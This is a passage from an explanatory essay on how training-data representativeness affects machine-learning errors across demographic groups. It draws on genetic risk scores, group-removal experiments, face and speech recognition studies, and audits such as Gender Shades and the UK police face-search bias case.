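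They tried it on polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict disease. Real data for these scores are badly skewed. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) reports that for one trait, whether a person ever starts smoking, European-ancestry samples were about 22 times larger than African-ancestry ones.

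Cai and colleagues simulated the genomes of 200,000 people of European descent and 200,000 of African descent, and gave 5% of each group a made-up disease. Treatment cost 5 units and was worth 100 to anyone who would otherwise fall ill, so it was worth giving to people whose risk was above 5%. They measured a risk score's quality by the average benefit per person when treatment was based on it. The developer started with 500 samples from each group and could pay for 5,000. Each sample consisted of one person with the disease and one without.

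With 500 samples the benefit was 0.16 for the European group and 1.69 for the African group. With 5,000 it was 0.45 and 2.31. The African group therefore had the better score throughout and also gained more from extra data. Three simple rules handled this badly:

- Matching the population of the United States put most of the budget into the European group, where it did less good.
- Equal numbers did better for the African group, but took no account of how much each batch helped.
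- Always sampling the group with the worse results spent every batch on the European group. It gave up a large benefit for one group in return for almost nothing for the other.

The adaptive procedure came close to the best achievable result for a wide range of weights. Even when the weights matched the two groups' shares of the population, it collected more African-ancestry samples than population sampling did and produced a higher total benefit.

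The simulation is a useful test of the procedure but not evidence about real genetics, because Cai and colleagues deliberately chose disease variants that were more common in the African group, which reversed the usual disadvantage. They also note that retraining after each batch can be expensive, and that it may be impossible to responsibly collect more of some data, such as records of people's contact with the police.

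The failure of the third rule matters for any developer who promises to wait until every group has the same error. If a group has the highest error because its floor is high, the developer could spend the whole delay collecting data that barely help.

### When one group's data can stand in for another's

Cai and colleagues give an invented example in which a group is better off when nobody collects its data. A researcher with a budget of 1,000 units wants to detect deforestation in four countries from satellite images. Labeling an image costs 1 unit, except in country 3, where it costs 2. Each image also helps the other three countries, at 30% of its full value. In country 2, local images have only half the usual value.

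Buying 200 images from each country gives an average performance of 18.8. The best plan buys 500 from country 1 and 500 from country 4, which raises the average to 21.4. Country 2 improves from 16.7 to 17.3 even though the plan buys none of its images, because the money is more effective when spent on countries 1 and 4. But country 3 falls from 19.5 to 17.3, so a researcher who cares especially about country 3 should reject the plan.

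According to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, a developer can generally accept less representative data that is cheaper when inputs and outcomes are related in similar ways across groups. If a group has unusual patterns, the developer may need to oversample it. It is hard to tell which case applies before paying for the data.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, propose a test for whether one group's data can substitute for another's. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and makes its prediction from that list. The researchers compare the representations of two groups among cases with the same true answer, such as men and women who both have a particular lung condition. If the representations overlap almost completely, the network is processing both groups the same way, and data from either group should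 suffice.

They measure the overlap by total variation distance, the largest possible difference between the two groups in the probability that a representation falls in any given region. It runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for completely separate ones. Suppose the distance is at most ε, and a developer trains only the network's final layer, once on each of two datasets that differ in their mix of groups. Alloula and colleagues proved that

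change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, no group's accuracy can change by more than five points, whatever the mix.

In the clearest demonstration, a network sorted handwritten digits, coloured red or green, into odd and even. Its representations did not separate the colours, and training on one colour worked for the other. They did separate digits under five from the rest, and accuracy on either set dropped sharply as its share of the training data fell. In chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, the distance between groups' representations also predicted how much the training mix affected accuracy. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor its high error predicted this reliably.

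In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the type of image raised accuracy by two to three percentage points. A hospital with such a model might gain more by collecting images from a different kind of scan than by waiting for demographically balanced data.

The test's estimate becomes unreliable when a group has few examples, and one group in the skin data had only 60. The researchers used broad pairs such as white and non-white, which could hide differences within each. They also warn that people could misuse the result to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups. A group's error can still be high even if it does not respond to the mix.

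Both outcomes occur in real genetic data. *Optimal strategies for learning multi-ancestry polygenic scores vary across traits* (Lehmann, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2023) used UK Biobank, a large British health database, to predict 15 traits in people of African ancestry. It compared scores trained on about 5,000 people of African ancestry with ones trained on about 300,000 people of European ancestry. The smaller dataset gave better predictions for two traits, both related to red blood cell size, while the larger one did better for seven, including height, body mass index and asthma.

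The reason seems to be which genetic variants predict each trait. For height, most of the predictive power came from variants common in both populations. For the average size of red blood cells, much of it came from variants common in people of African ancestry but rare in people of European ancestry, so a European dataset contains little information about them, however large it is.

The best available score for a group can still be a poor one. *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for body mass index* (2026) combined data from five ancestry groups, and the combined score performed best in all five. But it explained only 2.60% of the variation in body mass index among people of African ancestry, compared with 9.88% among people of European ancestry.

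"African ancestry" may be too broad a group. In *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* (2026), a score built from Southern African data predicted kidney function better in one African cohort than scores built from Eastern African, Western African or worldwide data. This is weak evidence, since even the best score explained only 0.11% of the variation.

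Some laws also require one model for everyone, which changes the best way to collect data. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) studied a lender that must score two groups of applicants with a single linear formula. If the groups' ideal formulas are similar, the lender should collect more data from the group that has more weight in its objective or whose outcomes are noisier. If the ideal formulas are very different and the lender does not already know the spread of applicants' characteristics in each group, it should move towards equal numbers, because it needs good data on both groups to find the best compromise. More data cannot make one formula ideal for two groups that need different ones, so the compromise adds to the error floor for at least one of them.

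### An invented example: release now or wait a year

Every number in this example is invented. People now make a certain kind of decision about group B and are wrong 10% of the time. A developer has a system whose error for B follows a simple version of the scaling law:

error = 0.05 + 1.5/√n

With the developer's 400 examples, the error is 0.125, which is worse than the human rate, but with 10,000 examples it would fall to 0.065, below the human rate. B faces 10,000 decisions a month, and the developer looks 36 months ahead.

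If the developer waits, people go on making the decisions during the 12 months it takes to collect the data. For the remaining 24 months, the better system makes 350 fewer errors a month than people would, so waiting saves B 8,400 errors.

If the developer releases the system now, it makes 250 more errors a month than people would. Without a repair, that comes to 9,000 extra errors over 36 months. Suppose instead that the developer brings the error down to 0.065 at month 6. B then suffers 1,500 extra errors and afterwards avoids 10,500, a net saving of 9,000. If q is the probability of this repair, and otherwise there is none, the expected cost to B is

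9,000 × (1 − q) − 9,000 × q = 9,000 − 18,000q errors.

Early release is better for B than waiting only if this is below −8,400, which requires q to be greater than about 0.97. The threshold is so high because, compared with waiting, a prompt repair saves B only 600 errors, while a missing repair adds 17,400. Even if a repair is guaranteed, early release is worse for B than waiting if the repair comes after month 7.

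If we add group A, with 40,000 examples, the same error curve and 90,000 decisions a month, the system's error rate for A is 0.0575 from the start. If people are also wrong about A 10% of the time, early release prevents 3,825 errors a month for A, or 45,900 over the year of waiting. That is more than the 17,400 errors by which B would be worse off if the system were never repaired, so a developer who counts only total errors should release now.

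A developer who gives priority to B, perhaps because its members are already worse off, may prefer to wait. With no chance of repair, waiting is better if an error for B counts more than about 2.6 times as much as an error for A. If the chance of repair is one half, an error for B has to count more than about 5.5 times as much.

Finally, suppose that people are wrong about B 20% of the time instead of 10%. The unrepaired system now makes 750 fewer errors about B each month than people would, starting from the first day. The table shows the errors that B avoids over 36 months, compared with leaving the decisions to people.

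| | Human error 10% | Human error 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 12 months | 8,400 | 32,400 |
| Release now, never repair | −9,000 | 27,000 |
| Release now, repair at month 6 | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Chance of repair above which early release is better for B | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The system and its data are the same in both columns. Whatever the chance of repair, waiting is better for B if people are wrong less than 9.5% of the time, and early release is better for B if they are wrong more than 24.5% of the time. The decision therefore depends on how good the existing alternative is, how likely a repair is and how much weight each group gets. A developer can measure how good the alternative is, and records of how long companies took to repair products already in use give some evidence on the chance of repair, but how to weight the groups is a moral choice.

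The length of the wait also matters. Abdulrahman and Trengove say that collecting diverse medical data may take years or even decades (*Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, 2025). If the wait in the example is 24 months and people are wrong 10% of the time, waiting saves B only 4,200 errors, and the required chance of repair falls from 0.97 to 0.73.

The example leaves out selective deployment, which here would mean releasing the system for A alone. When people are wrong about B 10% of the time, this is better than making both groups wait, because A benefits at once and B still gets its 8,400. Vandersluis and Savulescu point out that excluded groups can also benefit as "fast followers", because others encounter the system's faults first. But when people are wrong about B 20% of the time, excluding B for a year leaves it with 9,000 errors that even the poor system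 would have avoided. Selective deployment also requires a reliable way to tell who belongs to B.

The example also treats releasing and collecting data as alternatives, although a developer could do both. With human error at 20%, a developer who released now and still delivered the better system at month 12 would prevent 41,400 errors for B, 9,000 more than waiting would. Waiting is better for B in that column only if release makes the developer less likely to deliver the better system.

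The example weights all errors equally, though a missed cancer is usually much worse than a false alarm. It also leaves out the cost of collecting data and any faults that outsiders find only after release.

Perhaps the most serious simplification is that the developer knows the error rates exactly. To show with reasonable confidence that an error of 12.5% is really worse than the human 10%, a developer would need about 670 test examples from B. In the example it has only 400 altogether and has used them all for training.

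## Controlled experiments on adding and removing groups from training data

Researchers can test how much a group's examples matter by training the same model with and without them and comparing its errors on that group. The broadest such experiment found that removing a group often made little difference, especially for data in tables. Experiments on faces and voices have found much larger drops in accuracy.

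### Seven datasets with a group removed

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, used seven datasets popular in fairness research. Five are tables: Adult (American census records with incomes), Compas (criminal defendants), Crime (American communities), Folktables (newer census records) and German (loan applicants). The other two are collections of medical images, NIH (chest X-rays) and Fitzpatrick17k (photos of skin conditions).

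The researchers set aside an unaltered test set. They then removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the remaining data, trained a model and measured the equal opportunity gap on the test set. In a second experiment, they kept everyone but added label bias by changing some of the group's positive labels to negative. A positive label helps the person, such as good credit or a diagnosis that leads to treatment. They ran every version ten times.

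The table shows the average gaps for logistic regression (a simple statistical model) on tabular data and for neural networks on images. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the original data.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | 80% of group removed | All removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21* | 0.21* | 0.55* |
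| Adult, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29* | 0.43* | 0.63* |
| Compas, African-Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime, non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67* |
| Folktables, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German, aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25* |
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06* | 0.09* | 0.48* |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16* | 0.28* |

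Removing 80% of a group did not significantly change the gap on any dataset. Removing the whole group significantly widened it only for women in Adult and in the chest X-rays. Flipping a fifth of women's positive labels did as much damage on Adult as removing every woman, and more on the X-rays. Ceccon and colleagues concluded that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation in training data and that label bias matters more.

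Folktables provides the most convincing case of a group whose absence from the training data made almost no difference. The model correctly identified 79% of the group's employed people when the training data included the group and 78% when it did not. Employment probably depends on age, schooling and disability in much the same way across groups, so a model can learn the pattern from other groups' records.

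In Adult, the share of high-earning women the model correctly identified fell from 53% to 41% when the training data included no women. One possible reason is that Adult records whether someone is a husband or a wife. A model trained only on men can learn that husbands often earn over $50,000, but it learns nothing about wives. Even after the researchers removed 80% of the women, well over a thousand remained, which seems to have been enough.

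Removing unmarried people from the training data narrowed the gap for them. Only 7% of unmarried people earn over $50,000, compared with 45% of married people. A model trained on both groups probably learns to predict low incomes for unmarried people and so misses many who earn more. A model trained only on married people cannot learn this pattern.

The choice of model also matters. With a random forest, which can learn more complicated patterns than logistic regression, removing women from Adult widened the gap from 0.10 to 0.30. Removing the disadvantaged communities from Crime narrowed the gap there from 0.33 to 0.16.

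Some of the other small changes in the table are weak evidence that a group's data did not matter. The German dataset has only 1,000 applicants, so each test set contained about 11 young people with good credit, and one more mistake would lower the share recognised by nine percentage points. In Fitzpatrick17k, "dark" covered only the two darkest of six skin types, so the training data still included brown skin after the dark group was removed. On a measure that also counts false alarms, the removal left dark skin at a small but significant disadvantage.

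### Proxies and biased labels

A *proxy* is a feature that reveals which group someone belongs to, such as a first name on a résumé. Because of proxies, a model can treat groups differently even if its developer deletes the columns for race and gender.

Ceccon and colleagues measured how strongly other features act as proxies for group by training a second model to predict each person's group from those features. Its score is the probability that it rates a random member of the group as more likely to belong than a random non-member, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.998 for sex in the chest X-rays and 0.93 for gender in Adult, but only 0.69 for race in Compas and 0.68 in Folktables.

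When other features strongly predict group membership, a model can learn biased labels for one group and correct labels for the other. When the researchers changed all positive labels on women's X-rays to negative, the share of women's true cases that the model recognised fell from 44% to 3%, while the share for men rose slightly, from 46% to 52%. On the Adult dataset, they deleted the features that best predicted gender, one at a time, and found that label bias widened the gap between women and men less as more features were removed.

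When proxies are weak, label bias against one group can harm both groups. In Compas, a positive case is a defendant who does not reoffend. Flipping all the positive labels of African-American defendants cut the share of their positive cases that the model identified from 68% to 7%, and the share for white defendants fell from 85% to 22%. The gap between the groups hardly changed because the model had become nearly useless for both. Ceccon and colleagues describe label bias as less harmful when proxies are weak, but in Compas that is true only of the gap.

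*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) supports the finding about proxies with a separate experiment on medical images. Its researchers mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. They found no significant loss of accuracy when a classifier scored below 0.9 at telling the groups apart. Above 0.9, accuracy fell more the easier the groups were to tell apart, mostly for the mislabelled group.

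If a group's labels are biased, adding the group to the training data can be worse for its members than leaving it out. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray means disease in 60% of both men and women, but doctors miss one in five of the women's cases. The records will show disease in only 48% of women with the shadow. If a model trained on both sexes can tell them apart and reports disease whenever the chance is above 50%, it will report disease for men with the shadow but not for women. A model trained only on men would have reported it for both.

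Ceccon and colleagues tested this by flipping 20% of a group's positive labels and comparing models trained with and without the group. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight cases. The largest difference, 0.13, was for unmarried people in Adult. It was also the only difference larger than the spread between repetitions, and leaving out unmarried people had helped even when the labels were correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence that label bias can cancel the benefit of including a group, but weaker evidence that leaving the group out is better.

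### Faces and voices

Missing groups matter much more in face recognition, where the task is to tell whether two photos show the same person. Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, trained a model on photos of 28,000 people, 7,000 from each of four ethnic groups. They trained four more models, each without one of the groups, and tested them all on 6,000 pairs of photos per group.

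| Group tested | Accuracy with all groups in training | Without this group | Without one of the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 92.9% | 80.3% | 91.9–92.3% |
| Asian | 93.3% | 84.0% | 92.3–92.8% |
| Indian | 94.0% | 90.2% | 93.1–93.3% |
| Caucasian | 95.7% | 90.9% | 94.9–95.3% |

For African faces, the error rate almost tripled, from 7% to 20%. Leaving out a group also made the training set a quarter smaller, but the last column suggests that the smaller size raised the error rate by no more than about one percentage point.

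Removing only part of a group does much less harm. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025), researchers removed half of the African people from a similar training set of 28,000 people. Accuracy on African faces fell from 93.4% to 91.9% when they chose the half at random. It fell to 90.0% when they kept the 3,500 people whom an ethnicity classifier scored as least African, and to 92.8% when they kept the 3,500 with the highest scores. Counting the people in each group would not reveal this difference.

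Face detection, which only finds where the faces are in a picture, depends less than face recognition on which groups are in the training data. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, left out one ethnic group at a time while keeping the number of training images equal. The detector found 83.5% of Black faces when it had trained on none, compared with 85.7% to 86.5% when they left out Asian or Indian faces instead. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces did not make the detector worse at finding faces from the missing group. Detection is probably less affected because it relies on what all faces share, whereas recognition relies on the details that distinguish members of the same group.

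*Improving ASR Fairness for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech* (Bhattacharjee, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) studied speech recognition for children with cleft lip and palate, a condition that makes speech breathy and nasal. It replaced some of the typical speech in the training data with speech from these children, without increasing the number of recordings. The word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong, fell from 35.7% to 21.7% for OpenAI's Whisper model in English, and from 37.6% to 25.5% for an older kind of system in Kannada, an Indian language.

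*TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites an even larger improvement. Madden and colleagues collected about 43 hours of Jamaican Patois speech. The large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 89% on Patois, while a smaller version they trained further on Patois had a rate of 30%. According to the curve they fitted, each doubling of the data would lower the error rate by about a sixth.

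The results for gender look very different. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) further trained a small version of Whisper on 11 sets of recordings, in which women's share ranged from 0% to 100%. Before this training, the word error rate was 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men. After training on men only, it was 8.5% for women and 8.4% for men, the smallest gap of any mix. The test set had only 33 speakers and the results varied erratically between mixes, so the exact ranking of the mixes means little. But the model still improved for women when the added recordings included none, probably because OpenAI had already trained Whisper on a huge collection of speech that included women.

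Missing accents are harder to make up for. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, trained a speech model further on American English and tested it on six non-native accents:

- With a single American speaker, increasing the recordings to as much as 40 hours reduced errors on American speech, but the system still got about 20% of characters wrong on the non-native accents.
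- With five hours of recordings in total, using 15 American speakers instead of one cut the error on the non-native accents from 19.8% to 15.6%.
- Replacing up to four of 20 American speakers with people who had other native accents, such as Irish or Canadian, brought little benefit.

A developer who cannot yet record a missing accent should therefore recruit more speakers of the accents it can reach rather than record the same people for longer. Model size also matters. *PAREDA* (2026), a study of accented research discussions, found that smaller models trained further on Indian or Australian speech made many more errors on Chinese speakers, but a medium-sized model improved on all three accents after further training on just one.

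### Why some missing groups matter

Work by Alloula and colleagues helps explain these differences. They predict the effect of a missing group from how far a network separates the groups internally. In most of their experiments, they further trained a network that had already learned from every group. When they trained networks from scratch, the mix of groups affected a network's errors up to ten times as strongly.

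Their theory also explains why removing women from the chest X-ray training data did little harm, even though a separate classifier could tell women from men almost perfectly. If the disease looks alike in both sexes, the diagnostic network can use the same signs for everyone. Proxies for group membership can therefore make biased labels dangerous even when leaving a group out of the data does little harm.

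One of Alloula and colleagues' skin-image networks was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when its training data included none from that source. A developer who fills a gap with data from a different hospital may therefore change more than the mix of patients.

### When data from elsewhere lowers performance

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied what happens when a hospital adds other hospitals' records to its training data. They used data from 12 American hospitals and three kinds of model that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die. They scored each model by the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives.

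Adding one hospital's records to the training data could raise or lower a model's score. Records from hospital 443 raised the score at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. In another test, a simple model for hospital 199 scored 0.842 when trained on that hospital's own data. Adding data from the three hospitals with the most similar records raised the score to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, even though the dataset had grown. Adding a mixture of records from all the hospitals made no difference.

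Adding records from other hospitals reduces the errors that come from having too few examples, but it also shifts the model towards a different population. If four hospitals contribute equally, only a quarter of the records come from the hospital that will use the model. The scaling law for group error leaves out this shift. The effect of the shift also depends on the model, since a neural network for hospital 443 improved slightly even when the added records came from the three least similar hospitals.

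Demographics were a poor guide to which records would help. The share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53% across hospitals, but differences in race, age and sex did not significantly predict how well a model trained at one hospital worked at another. A better predictor was how easily a classifier could tell two hospitals' records apart. Models tended to transfer worse between hospitals whose records were easier to distinguish, but the correlation was only −0.30, so this measure explains less than a tenth of the variation.

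Adding data from other hospitals also had inconsistent effects on accuracy for whichever group a model was least accurate for. Data from the three most similar hospitals raised that accuracy from 58% to 83% at hospital 443, but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen, Raji and Chen think small samples probably caused the fall, since each hospital's test set had only 400 patients.

### What to require before release

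It makes sense to set separate requirements for test and training data. Every system needs enough correctly labelled test examples from each group, because otherwise nobody can tell whether leaving a group out of the training data matters as little as in Folktables or as much as in face recognition. Ceccon and colleagues recommend prioritising testing over training when data from disadvantaged groups is scarce. They also warn developers not to use their results as a blanket excuse to neglect inclusion.

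A developer can run the same kind of experiment on training data before deciding to wait. The developer removes a group's examples, retrains the model and measures how much the group's error rises. A large rise suggests that more examples could help. If the error hardly changes, the developer should check the labels and the model's inputs before paying for more data of the same kind. This test is unreliable when the group has very few examples, since removing 50 people out of 10,000 might change little even if adding 5,000 would help a lot.

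If the labels are biased, waiting for more data from the same source can make the system worse. Ceccon and colleagues propose checking whether a model ranks positive cases above negative ones less well for one group, which can be a warning sign of biased labels and requires no unbiased test data. Flipping labels affected this measure on almost every dataset, though barely on Compas. But the measure cannot distinguish biased labels from a real difference between groups, so a developer would still need independent evidence, such as a second doctor's diagnosis.

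The amount of data needed also depends on whether the developer starts from an existing model. Madden and colleagues needed only 43 hours of Patois speech to cut the error rate by two thirds because they could build on Whisper, which OpenAI had already released. This is a point in favour of early release, since outsiders with a small amount of data can improve a model for a group that its makers neglected. But Patois speakers who use the original Whisper still get the old errors.

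## Audits of products already in use

Outsiders can audit a company's product by sending it test cases with known answers, through the same interface that paying customers use, and counting the errors for each group. They usually can't remove a group from the training data and retrain the product, because companies rarely let them see the data or the model. An audit measures the gap in errors between groups but doesn't explain it. Repeating the audit later also shows whether the company has fixed the product.

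### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three products that classify faces as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++. Existing test sets had too few darker-skinned women to measure how often the products misclassified them. One set, which the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, included only about 22 darker-skinned women among its 500 people.

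The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the African and Nordic populations are mostly at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers merged these into "lighter" and "darker". They judged gender from names, titles and appearance. Each of the four groups, such as darker-skinned women, made up between 21% and 30% of the portraits.

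They ran the tests in April and May 2017. The table shows the share of each group whose gender the product got wrong.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Microsoft could truthfully have advertised an accuracy of almost 94% on this set, even though darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the people in it, accounted for well over half of each product's errors. The Face++ column also shows why it helps to split the results by skin type and gender together. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so its lower accuracy on darker-skinned people was due entirely to its results for women.

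The quality of the African parliaments' photographs doesn't explain most of the gap in error rates between darker- and lighter-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent in quality and 91 of the 437 members had lighter skin. The products still misclassified 24% to 36% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned women. Underrepresentation in the training data might explain the gap, but none of the companies had published what data they used.

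### What the companies did next

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company.

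| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini report that error rates for this group fell by 17.7% to 30.4%, meaning percentage points. IBM's 17.7-point drop only halved its error rate, while Microsoft cut its error rate by more than 90%. Overall error also fell for all three products, so the companies didn't narrow the gap between groups by making their products much worse for anyone.

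Amazon and Kairos serve as a rough comparison group. In 2018, their products classified every lighter-skinned man correctly, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were about the same as the named companies' had been in 2017. This suggests that the named companies' improvement was not just part of an industry-wide trend.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that publicity helped. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved as much as the companies tested that year, but from a worse start. The comparison group is also only two companies, and the researchers didn't pick them at random. They chose Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed *Gender Shades*, so Kairos had certainly felt some of the pressure. IBM fixed its product so soon after it was notified that it may have started the work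 before then.

The companies' replies suggest they relied heavily on new data. IBM wrote that "AI systems are only as effective as the data they're trained on", and Microsoft and Kairos published similar statements. None gave enough detail for outsiders to separate the effect of new data from that of other changes. IBM also assembled a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photos, without asking the people in them. Amazon, responding to a separate audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, said life would be much worse "if we outlawed new technology" because some people might abuse it.

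In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law on the technology.

### Repairing only what the test measures

A company that knows it will be tested again on the same photos can improve its score without improving the product much for people who aren't in them. Buolamwini and Gebru's photos were not public in 2018, but their paper gave enough detail to rebuild the set, and IBM tested its new version on a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women because it counted only answers in which its system was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and got 17%. A second balanced set of different people would show how much of the improvement carries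 over to other faces.

Fixing software that guesses gender does not fix face recognition, a separate task that can lead the police to a suspect. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition for the US government, published results for 189 algorithms. When comparing two photos, many of them falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. However, NIST also found that some of the most accurate algorithms did not have this disparity when searching a database of police photos.

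Better training data reduces some of these errors but not others. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches between strangers can occur even with perfect photos and can result from underrepresentation in the training data. Failures to match two photos of the same person depend more on the photos. Poor lighting of dark skin can cause these failures, as can a camera set at the wrong height for someone very tall or short. A developer could wait years for representative data and still see them wherever customers install cameras badly.

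False match rates still differ widely between demographic groups for some current algorithms. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains results from searching a gallery of border photos for people who aren't in it. In one example, the false match rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. In another, it was 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women, and in a third, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

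These ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery, since having more people who look similar creates more chances of a false match. But the gallery held only about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, far too few to account for a ratio of 200. It held fewer West African women than East European women, so their number in the gallery can't explain their higher rate either.

Grother (2026), the scientist who presents NIST's results, reports "broad durable gains" in accuracy in the talk *Face Recognition*. One algorithm, set to allow about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall, falsely matched pairs of young men from Poland once in 24,000 comparisons and pairs of young men from Ghana once in 1,550. Grother also warns about customers who keep using old algorithms.

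### A known fault in Britain's police database

Police in Britain search about 19 million custody photos for faces captured by CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras, roughly 25,000 times a month. The software gives each custody photo a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more correct matches but also returns more false ones.

In winter 2023 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who wasn't in the database returned a match. At a low threshold this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

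The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes the fault more mildly. It reports that, at the setting the police use, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database, and was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances". But citing documents they obtained, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say what the current threshold setting was.

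The same documents show that police chiefs learned of the results in September 2024. They ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later they reversed the order because forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. That fall includes false matches as well as real ones, so it doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost.

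The public learned of the test in December 2025. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had found out only the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had disclosed the test earlier.

A newer version of the software had been available for some time. The police were running Cognitec's version 5.5, released in 2020, while the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. When customers run their own copies of a product, a fix can help the people affected only after each customer installs it.

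The Home Office says it has bought a replacement that can run without significant differences between groups, and it planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. It also says a trained operator and an investigator check every match before the police act on it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said the police had deployed the software "without adequate safeguards".

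### Speech recognition since 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) audited products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The audit used recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, with 2,141 short clips from each group matched by speaker age, speaker gender and clip length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's product did best, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%.

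Average error rates understate the difference in how useful the transcripts were. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong counts as unusable, the transcripts were unusable for 23% of clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of clips of white speakers.

The researchers then looked for the cause. The products' vocabularies included about 98% to 99% of the words that either group used, so vocabulary wasn't the problem. Publicly available language models, which predict the next word from the previous ones, predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better. The researchers also compared 206 phrases that a Black speaker and a white speaker had both said word for word, and the error rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers. This suggests that differences in pronunciation and rhythm caused the gap, and Koenecke and colleagues think the likely underlying cause was too little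 recorded speech from Black people in the training data.

The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so some of the gap could be regional. However, errors rose with the number of features of African American English in a clip. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few of these features, the error rate was close to that for white Californians.

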